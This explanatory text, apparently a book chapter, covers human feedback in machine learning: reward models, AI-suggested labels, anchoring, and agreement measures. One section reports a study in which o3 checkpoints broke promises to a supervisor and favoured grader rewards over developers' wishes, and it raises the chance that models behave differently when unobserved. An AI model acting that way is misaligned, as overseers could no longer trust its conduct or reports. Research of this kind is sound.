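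People who edited the tree could predict the model's answers much better, and the model came closer to the guideline. But editing by hand lowered its performance on the original data by 19 points. A rewritten question applies to every case, including those the old tree got right. Software that could check the edits against the original data recovered about half of the loss.

The gain in understanding is real but easy to overrate, because people can naturally predict the output of rules they wrote themselves. One participant said they knew the rule well because they had created it. Some did learn more than their own rules. A pharmacy student wondered why the software kept treating age as a minor cause of heart disease, and concluded that it was a weaker factor in the data than they had assumed. In an earlier round of 14 interviews, another participant said that the more they pursued accuracy,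 the less they used logic. Most people in that round preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, as a researcher usually would. PaTAT, the thematic analysis tool, uses editable rules mainly to help people rework their codes.

### Correcting the reason for an answer

When a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, a person has no label to correct. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) starts from a well-known case. A model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did do better in the records, but only because hospitals gave them better care from the start. Using the model to decide who needs care would have put asthma patients in danger.

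Their remedy is to let people mark the inputs that should not matter, and to penalize the model during training for relying on them. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is larger when the model does worse. Ross and colleagues add a term to it:

Loss = −Σ y × log(ŷ) + λ₁ × Σ (A × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

- The first term covers right answers. Here ŷ is the probability the model gives to each label, and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The term is small when the correct label gets a high probability.
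- The second term covers right reasons. A is 1 if a person marked this input of this item as irrelevant and 0 if not. The slope measures how much the model's output would change if the input changed slightly. (Technically, it is the derivative, with respect to that input, of the log probabilities added up over all labels.) The term is therefore zero unless the model reacts to something that a person marked.
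- The third term is a standard one that keeps the weights θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

In the comment about the Riverside clinic, suppose the word "Riverside" has a weight of 1.2 because many angry comments came from that clinic, and the other words add up to 1.0. A standard classifier turns the total of 2.2 into a 0.90 probability of mistrust. The label is "mistrust", so the first term of the loss is −ln(0.90) = 0.11. With two labels, the slope for a word is (1 − 2 × probability) × weight, here −0.8 × 1.2 = −0.96. If a staff member has marked "Riverside" as irrelevant and λ₁ is 1, the second term adds (−0.96)² = 0.92, for a loss of 1.03. If the weight on "Riverside" were zero, the probability would fall to 0.73 and the first term would rise to 0.31, but the second term would disappear, leaving a loss of 0.31. Training therefore moves the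 weight toward zero. It can then lower the loss further by raising the weights of words such as "paid".

In a classifier this simple, the office could just delete "Riverside" from the word list. The penalty is more useful in a neural network, where the same input can matter in one item and not in another, and where people's marks may be imprecise. Deleting an input removes it from every item, but a penalized input can still have some influence if the labels strongly support it.

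Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They put a small gray square in one corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, because it relied on the squares. The same network scored 96% when trained on ordinary digit images. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, the test score returned to 96%.

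The experimenters knew exactly where to mark because they had planted the squares. Real users have to notice the problem first, and marking takes time. In a simpler experiment with colored grids, the method needed about 1,000 marked images, 5% of the dataset, to switch the network from one valid rule to another. It needed only 50 when every training batch included marked images. Marking also depends on single inputs meaning something to a person, which is true of words and of squares in a corner, but hardly of an arbitrary pixel. The office can't choose λ₁ by checking which value does best on held-out comments if those comments come from the same clinics, because "Riverside" would help there too. Ross and colleagues suggest setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equally large.

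When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, the software can train one model, mark the inputs it relied on most, and train a second model not to rely on them. A person then compares the models and picks the one that relies on relevant inputs. With the digit images, only the first model relied on the squares.

The clinic's name might be what the researcher most needs to keep. If people who mention Riverside are angrier than others, something may have happened there that could explain why they read the vaccination campaign as they do. Marking the name "irrelevant" only means that it is irrelevant to flagging comments.

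### What correcting a model does to trust in it

Correcting a model can also change what people think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes drawn around human faces. The boxes supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had drawn them by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 images. Everyone judged whether each image was right. Half the participants also had to fix the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and were told that the system would use their corrections between rounds. Over the three rounds, the accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

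Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system trusted it less and rated it as less accurate than people who only judged its answers, whether the system improved, stayed the same or got worse. They had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections. The effects were modest. Giving corrections accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far off people's accuracy estimates were. The researchers think the effort of fixing an error makes it more memorable, while a correct answer passes quickly.

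Smith-Renner and colleagues found a different effect on trust with their weak email classifier. People who gave feedback trusted it more and were less frustrated than people who could not, while people who saw explanations trusted it less because the explanations exposed its odd choice of words. The results may differ because participants expected the classifier to use their feedback after the session, so they were rating something they thought would soon improve. Their ratings of its current accuracy agree with Honeycutt and colleagues' findings, since people who named words rated the classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback. In a second experiment, with 180 people and a classifier that was right 94.4% of the time, people who were asked for words but shown no explanation trusted the classifier less than people who were neither asked for feedback nor shown an explanation.

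Many participants also misjudged how such systems learn. In the first experiment, 47% of those who had given no feedback still expected the classifier to improve. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes, although it had received no information about which answers were wrong.

Lower trust is a problem for the health office if staff start to ignore correct flags. It matters less to a researcher who reads the comments anyway. Remembering the classifier's errors better may even help the researcher, because misclassified comments are often ones that the category does not fit.

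### Choosing between two outputs

Labels, rules and marked inputs all require a fixed set of answers. A language model's reply to a worried parent has no single correct form, and few people could write down what makes one good. Reading two replies and picking the better one is much easier. Preference feedback turns many such choices into a way to score any reply.

The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every reply has a score r, and that the chance of a person choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

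P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is a program that predicts these scores. Developers usually start from a trained language model and replace its last layer, which normally outputs a probability for each possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of replies to the same question that people have compared. For each pair, the loss is −ln P(chosen reply beats rejected reply). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply 1 point lower, in which case training adjusts the weights to reverse the order. After enough pairs, the model can also score replies that nobody has compared.

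The developers then train the language model that writes the replies. Typically they first fine-tune it on good replies written by people. Next comes reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries things and receives a reward for each. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People do not have to read these replies, so the scores can go on steering the model through far more text than anybody could compare. To stop it from drifting toward strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty:

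Objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which active learning also uses to measure disagreement within a committee. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it started and the less it can change to raise its score.

### What one score leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater. Suppose the office wants to reply to the writer who waited three months for a scan. Reply A apologizes for the wait, and reply B gives only facts about the vaccine. A hundred raters each compare the two replies ten times, with other pairs mixed in.

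In one scenario, 60 raters choose A every time and 40 choose B every time. In another, all 100 raters waver, and each chooses A six times out of ten. Either way, A wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. If p is the predicted chance that A wins, the total loss is

−600 × ln(p) − 400 × ln(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The reward model ends up with the same scores whether the population is split between two settled, opposed views or has a mild shared leaning.

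Reinforcement learning can then push the 60% close to 100%. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the new model writes A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the new model writes A 98% of the time and the 40 people who always wanted plain facts almost never get them.

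Scores can also hide a disagreement completely. Suppose there is a third reply, C, and the raters form three equal groups that rank the replies, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

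The office could identify the groups of 60 and 40 if it had recorded who made each choice and had asked people more than once. If every rater compares A and B only once, the vote is 60 to 40 in both scenarios, and no analysis of these votes alone can tell the scenarios apart. The researcher would rather ask some of the 40 what put them off the apology. They may have read it as a tactic, in which case the researcher would learn a good deal about their mistrust.

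### From human choices to automated graders

Preference feedback had its early successes in games. OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games by showing a person two short clips and asking which looked better. Several programs learned to play well without access to the game's score, and in some games they did better than programs trained on the score. OpenAI later used the method to improve summaries and to make language models follow instructions, and that work led to ChatGPT.

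Companies still use reward models, but they now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning with graders that need no human opinion, such as tests that check whether a program runs correctly. A person writes the test or the grading instructions, and software applies them to huge numbers of attempts. This extends the person's standards much further, but it also creates a gap between what the person wants and what the grader rewards, and the model learns only from what the grader rewards.

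What a grader rewards and what a model's developer wants usually coincide, so watching a model do good work doesn't reveal which of them it is following. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse.

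Each copy then got a coding task that it could not complete without a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers counted how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

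The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents had led it to expect from the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on 14 coding tests and four versions of o3. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with what users, company leaders or an invented EU law required. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the models' choices changed much less over training, so the shift toward the grader was not simply a result of later versions absorbing documents better.

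The method has weak points. To check it, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It mostly did, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader. The rise over training was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early version break promises much less often than usual, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The study also did not use the o3 version that OpenAI released, which went through safety training as well.

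The grader in these experiments was an automated code checker. The same thing could plausibly happen with a reward model fitted to human choices, which is also a grader, though Højmark and colleagues did not test this. If it does, human feedback would teach a model what people approve of, and the model could behave differently when it finds signs that nobody is grading.

### Training toward models that people can follow

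Most feedback concerns what a model outputs. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, collected feedback on the model itself, by measuring how long people took to work out what it would do. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, and the idea is to search among them for one that is easy to follow. In symbols, they look for the model M that maximizes

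P(data given M) × P(M)

The first factor, the likelihood, is high for any model above a chosen accuracy. The second, the prior, usually reflects a designer's assumption, for instance that smaller models are better. Lage and colleagues based the prior on people's response times instead, so models that people can follow quickly get a higher value.

The researchers first trained 500 decision trees for each task and kept those above the required accuracy, which was 95% for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms and 80% for predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants then saw a tree and the details of a case, and had to work out the tree's answer. Testing every tree on people would have taken too long, so after each round a statistical model estimated the response times for untested trees from the times for similar ones, with a margin of uncertainty. The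 researchers next tested the tree with the lowest estimate after subtracting the margin, which favored trees that looked easy and trees they knew little about. The search ran for ten rounds with eight questions each.

Response times fell over the rounds to about the level of the best trees chosen by standard measures of simplicity. But the differences were not statistically significant, and only seven people did the census task and nine the mushroom task, all machine-learning researchers. Practice probably explains little of the drop, because one person who repeated the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. An earlier attempt with crowdworkers had failed because their times varied too much.

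The mushroom search ended at the tree with the fewest branching points and the shortest paths, while the census search ended at the tree that used the fewest facts about a person. A designer who had picked one definition of simplicity in advance would have chosen the wrong tree for at least one of the two datasets.

For the 5,000 vaccination comments, a search like this might produce a tree that flags a comment if it contains "paid" or "rushed" and does not contain "thank you". The researcher could understand the tree in seconds and see that it would not flag the comment about the three-month wait for a scan. They would still have to read that comment to work out what its writer meant.

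## What happens when people review the model's suggestions

Because of language models, the most common loop is now one in which people review labels that a model suggests. A model trained on huge amounts of general text can label the health office's comments from a written instruction alone, such as "Does this comment express mistrust of vaccination or of the people who recommend it?" The office runs the model over all 4,000 unread comments, and staff approve or change each label. Practitioners call the model's labels pre-annotations. The approved labels may go straight into a report or become the ground truth for the next model.

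Reviewing the model's suggested labels saves the most work if staff can spot the mistakes in them. Many comments have more than one reasonable reading, which makes it unclear what would count as a mistake in their labels.

### Whether the pair is more accurate than either alone

Researchers compare a human-AI pair with two baselines: the person working alone, and whichever of the two does better alone, which is harder to beat. To combine experiments that measured different things, they express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group.

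*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI systems that did not generate text. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

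In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They point to a set of experiments that used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
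| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Results also varied by task. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the model alone when people chose among fixed options, as the office's staff do (−0.27). Pairs did slightly better when people produced something open-ended (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

The result has held up with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new studies appear. By October 2026 it had covered 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without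 eight outliers. Smaller studies reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

Part of the shortfall in both analyses probably comes from picking the higher of two scores after the fact, which favors whichever side was lucky. A real office also doesn't know in advance which side is better. But luck can't explain a case like the hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 points ahead. The 2026 analysis also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, whereas both do the whole task when staff review labels.

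So having staff review every label should help if they apply the office's definition of mistrust more accurately than the language model does, but it will probably make the results worse if the model is more accurate.

### Which mistakes reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control the mistakes, and four of the seven that counted toward the results were wrong.

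People judged about two-thirds of the statements correctly, while someone who rejected every statement would have scored 57%. They caught 82% of garbled digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of numbers that were wrong only under the rules for what counts as an emission, although those rules were on every screen. Nobody in the study worked without suggestions, so we cannot tell from it whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

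Half of the participants had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Participants who had expressed skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts did.

Wrong labels on comments mostly resemble the errors that people caught 31% of the time. If the model labels the comment about the three-month wait for a scan "complaints about phone calls", there is no typo to notice, so a staff member will see the problem only if they have interpreted the comment themselves.

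### An experiment with vaccine conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how people review a model's suggestions, using material much like the health office's. The study took 200 quotes from 28 small-group conversations about the pandemic and vaccine decisions, which New York City's health department and its partners organized in 2022. Community workers wrote a codebook of 20 labels for these conversations, including "Mistrust or Skepticism". Another 200 quotes came from a similar project in Boston, which had its own codebook of 41 labels.

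They registered their hypotheses in advance and hired 410 crowdworkers. Each worker saw about 20 quotes and ticked every label that applied. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked unaided. Others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, in one of three forms:

- a line of text after the quote that listed the suggested labels;
- the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI;
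- labels already highlighted on the answer form.

The team repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and with the Boston quotes. These are the main results for New York with GPT-4:

| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
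| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's labels as ground truth | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Quotes labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain text) |

The suggestions did not save time, although people may have spent the extra seconds answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. With Llama's suggestions, the first figure in the table rose to 65%, and Llama's F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

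People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community's concerns better. With or without suggestions, people gave wrong answers to about 12% of the simple questions that tested whether they understood the task. But the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the questions could detect people who weren't paying attention but not people who were reading less closely.

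"Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, but it tied for second most common in the labels made with plain-text suggestions. An analyst using the labels made with suggestions would have given the city a different account of why people got vaccinated.

The participants had no particular tie to these communities, and Schroeder and colleagues note that people with expertise or a personal connection might resist suggestions more. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each received a single instruction. Newer models make fewer obvious errors, but their suggestions are probably more plausible, so it's hard to predict whether people would follow them less often.

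### Anchoring or good advice

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the term familiar in the 1970s. But people can also follow a suggestion because it is right. The unaided labels in the New York experiment were the majority votes of five strangers, each of whom had about a minute per quote and 20 labels to keep in mind, so they surely missed some labels that applied.

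In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labeled more than 10,000 texts for what each text revealed about the speaker. An expert later rechecked texts on which the annotators and a language model had disagreed. The annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many of the texts that fit, often around half. The model caught some of these, including an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. The proportion missed would be lower among ordinary texts, since the rechecked texts were chosen for disagreement. Still, some of the 15 extra "Basing decisions on data" labels may have been correct.

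Comparing reviewers with experts helps separate the two explanations. In *SenseMate*, Overney, Saldías and colleagues gave 180 beginners suggestions from a model trained on experts' labels of people's experiences in Boston. The beginners took 49 seconds longer per item. Their agreement with one another rose by 29% and their match with the experts' labels rose by 10%, so the suggestions moved them toward the experts. The two percentages are on different scales, but we would expect a larger rise in agreement if the beginners also adopted some of the same wrong suggestions.

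Another test is whether people follow good advice more than bad. In the experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with a program's estimate in view. The researchers calculated how far each specialist moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (program's estimate − own first estimate)

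A specialist who first estimates 40%, sees the program's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The specialists' average weight was 0.51. Moving halfway is sensible if the specialist and the program are about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel out. But the specialists moved toward the program's estimate whether this made their own estimate better or worse.

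Because the only labels are "mistrust" and "no mistrust", a staff member can't move partway toward the model's suggestion. Someone who gives the model's opinion some weight will keep their own label when they feel sure and take the model's when they are undecided. If so, anchoring should be weak when the text states the answer and strong when the text is ambiguous.

Two studies that found little anchoring fit this pattern. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists edited a language model's drafts of structured cancer records. They then redid 196 cases without the drafts, and their agreement with each other was unchanged in 72 of 93 comparisons. These records mostly contain facts already stated in the pathology reports. However, the researchers compared the pathologists with each other rather than with the drafts, and the pathologists had seen the cases before.

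Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people label surveillance videos, half of them with suggested segments and labels. People were 23% faster with suggestions and marked the events more consistently, but the variety of labels hardly changed. Much of the work was marking when each event started and ended, and a suggestion can speed that up without settling what the event was. This was a small pilot, and the researchers do not rule out subtler anchoring.

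### How a score can rise while the model stays the same

The main danger for the health office is how it measures the model. In the earlier example, the model flagged 40 of the 50 mistrustful comments that staff had found on their own, plus 20 others, which gives an F1 score of 0.73.

Now suppose the staff had seen the model's labels while they read. They approve 15 of the 20 false alarms, because each could be read as expressing mistrust. They notice only 3 of the 10 comments that the model missed. Their list has 58 comments, and the model flagged 55 of them. The same model now has a precision of 55/60, or 0.92, a recall of 55/58, or 0.95, and an F1 score of 0.93.

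The New York experiment showed this kind of effect on "Mistrust or Skepticism", the label closest to the office's. GPT-4's F1 score for that label was 0.65 when measured against labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.94 when measured against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Experts can inflate a model's scores in the same way. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about India's AI policy. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another while seeing GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's precision was 44% when measured against the unaided labels and 71% when measured against the labels experts assigned after seeing its own. Its recall was 58% and 80%, respectively.

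With suggestions, Cohen's kappa between the experts and GPT-4, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.44 to 0.72. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 3 points, and another's by 55. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, unlike the crowdworkers. With four people and four transcripts, the size of these effects is very uncertain, but agreement was higher with suggestions on every transcript.

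If the office trains its next model on approved labels, that model will learn some of the old model's mistakes as ground truth. Having several people approve each label is a weak safeguard, because they have all seen the same suggestion.

### Narrower readings

An inflated F1 score may not matter to the university researcher, but anchoring can change which topics they find. Choi and colleagues' experts had to agree on a list of topics before assigning them. Two experts worked unaided and found 14 and 21 topics, or 27 different topics between them. The other two started with 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had already labeled. They ended with a joint list of 12, mostly by merging or deleting GPT-4's topics. The two pairs read different interviews, which may explain part of the gap.

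All four experts then agreed on a list of 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it covered only 6 to 7% of the material.

Reviewers can reject a bad suggestion more easily than they can notice a missing one. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three qualitative researchers treated an AI tool's codes as provisional and deleted those that lost the context. One rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the interviewee was still committed to their work. But the study did not compare the three with researchers who worked without the tool, so it can't show which codes they might have thought of on their own.

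When a team shares a model, one person's reading can also influence another's. Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023), in *CoAIcoder*, tested software that trains on the codes a team has already written and suggests them for new passages. They assigned 32 pairs of trained coders to four ways of working: without AI, with a separate model for each coder, with a shared model at different times, and with a shared model at the same time. Sharing a model helped pairs work faster and reach initial agreement sooner, but their final codes were less varied. Two researchers who want independent readings of the vaccination comments would lose some of that independence by sharing such a model.

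The length of the codes matters too. In *Impact of Human-AI Interaction on User Trust and Reliance*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2023) had 30 people code texts with software of the same kind. People relied on suggestions more when the codes were short, and less when they coded whole paragraphs or wrote long codes, although they found the suggestions more helpful for this harder work. A short code fits many passages, so a suggestion of it will often be acceptable. "Distrust", for example, would fit hundreds of the vaccination comments without explaining any of them. The researchers warn that relying too much on such suggestions can produce results that look focused but are shallow.

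Suggestions also made the New York participants more confident, which is a further problem for interpretive research because people who feel they understand a community better have less reason to go back to the transcripts. Reflexive thematic analysis becomes harder too, because researchers may not remember which of their ideas came from the model.

### Protecting people's own judgment

A simple remedy for anchoring is to show people suggestions only after they have recorded their own answers. The *WhoSaidIt* team did this because Choi, Schroeder and their colleagues had found this effect. In *Ethical analysis of childhood vaccination information processes among Turkish parents*, an interpretive study based on 13 interviews, two coders also finished coding before they looked at each other's codes or those that Google's NotebookLM had extracted.

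Staff can then check for oversights by looking again at comments where the model's label differs from theirs, and the researcher can reread those comments for a meaning they missed. But this order saves no reading time. It also doesn't prevent anchoring at the second stage, since the pathology specialists made their own estimates first and still moved about halfway. The office should therefore keep the first answers separately and use them to score the model.

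The office can't label all 4,000 comments this way without giving up the savings that made the model attractive. It can instead draw a random sample of 300 for staff to label unaided, and review the model's labels on the rest. The sample gives an honest F1 score. It can also correct the model's count of mistrustful comments, using methods that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. In the simplest version:

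Estimated share = model's share in all comments + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 18.5% of all comments. In the sample, it flags 54 of 300 (18%) and staff flag 45 (15%). The estimate is 18.5 + (15 − 18) = 15.5%. If the model and the staff disagree on only 15 of the 300 comments, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 points from the 300 staff labels alone. The method corrects for a model that flags too many or too few comments, but it assumes the staff's unaided labels are correct.

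The researcher can also read 50 random comments and write notes before opening the model's codes. Anything in the notes that the model's codes don't cover is something the researcher might have missed by only reviewing the model's work.

Some remedies use the model's own uncertainty. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites evidence that people become less accurate when a language model gives them wrong labels. It suggests having a second model pick out doubtful labels for people to redo. This focuses people's effort where it is likely to be useful, but people don't review wrong labels that were given with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness.

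Disagreement between models may be a better signal. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models labeled alike, but only 60% on texts the models labeled differently. The office could run several models and hide their suggestions whenever they disagree, because a suggestion is most likely to change the decision on those comments.

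Schroeder and colleagues propose showing people the model's confidence or alternative ideas, though they did not test this. For the comment about the scan, the software might offer two readings: that the writer thinks the health service puts its own targets before patients, or that the writer is annoyed by the calls and has no view on the vaccine. Someone choosing between them would have to go back to the comment, but might still never think of a third reading. Models trained on much the same text could all leave out the same one.

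## What counts as a correct answer

A model's F1 score can depend on who did the labeling, even when nobody has seen the model's suggestions. Suppose two readers at the health office, A and B, independently label the same 100 comments. Both choose "mistrust" for 30 comments and "no mistrust" for 40. Of the remaining 30, only A chooses "mistrust" for 15, and only B chooses it for the other 15. A classifier whose output matched A's labels exactly would have an F1 score of 1 with A's labels as ground truth and 0.67 with B's.

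The same thing happens with tasks that seem to have clear answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used new human labels for images of handwritten digits. In one comparison, the same models scored about 3% higher against the new labels than against the original ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

A and B agree on 70 of the 100 comments, but two people who picked labels at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

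κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader chose "mistrust" for 45 comments and "no mistrust" for 55. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, both would have chosen "mistrust" for about 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the comments and "no mistrust" for about 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.505, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495 ≈ 0.39.

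A kappa of 1 means that the readers agreed on everything, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would produce.

The minimum acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls 0.39 "fair" and 0.70 "substantial". UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls 0.70 "moderate" and starts "fair" at 0.41. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte point out in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2019) that Landis and Koch themselves described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff, who devised a related measure called alpha, considers 0.8 the customary minimum and 0.667 the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions.

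Kappa also depends on how common a label is. In *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, two researchers coded the same transcripts and agreed on 97.85% of the material, but their kappa was only 0.41. For a single code, those figures would be consistent with each researcher applying it to about 2% of the text. They would then agree about 96% of the time by chance, because both would leave nearly everything uncoded.

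Expertise does not guarantee a high kappa either. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites values of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting reduced blood supply from recordings of brain activity.

### The 30 comments on which the readers split

The office needs one label per comment to train an ordinary classifier. It would probably ask a third person to label the 30 disputed comments, then use the majority label for each. The dataset would then hold 100 labels, with no record of which 30 were disputed.

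Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labeling. They describe majority voting as the standard practice and argue that the usual agreement measures encourage projects to get rid of dissent. For example, if the office discards the 30 comments that A and B dispute, the two readers agree on all 70 that remain, and kappa rises from 0.39 to 1, though neither has read anything more carefully.

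Stricter instructions can have a similar effect. The office could add a rule that complaints about appointments or phone calls never count as mistrust. Both readers would then label the comment about the three-month wait for a scan "no mistrust", whatever they thought its writer meant. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe a real case in which people labelled a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the chaos of the nation's capital. The guidelines told them to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to record that she was located in the capital. Aroyo and Welty found that such rules removed disagreement without improving the quality of the labels.

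The university researcher would start with the 30 disputed comments. In some, A will have clicked the wrong button. In others, B may count any doubt as mistrust while A counts only doubts about motives. Perhaps A knows that the Riverside clinic stopped taking walk-in patients last year, and so hears anger in a remark that B takes as a question about opening hours. Some comments will support both readings no matter how much A and B know.

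In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates slips from plausible differences in labeling and calls the latter human label variation. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. A majority vote doesn't distinguish a slip from a plausible minority reading, and Plank regards telling them apart as an important open challenge. With 30 comments, the researcher can ask A and B why they chose as they did.

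### Training and scoring with every label

Machine-learning researchers who take label variation seriously keep all the labels. Aroyo and Welty had crowdworkers choose which medical relation a sentence expressed, such as "treats" or "causes", and counted the choices for each sentence. For one sentence, all 13 choices were the same relation, while for another, 12 choices were spread over five options. Workers agreed completely on a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that described using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, and so only suggested that antibiotics treat the disease.

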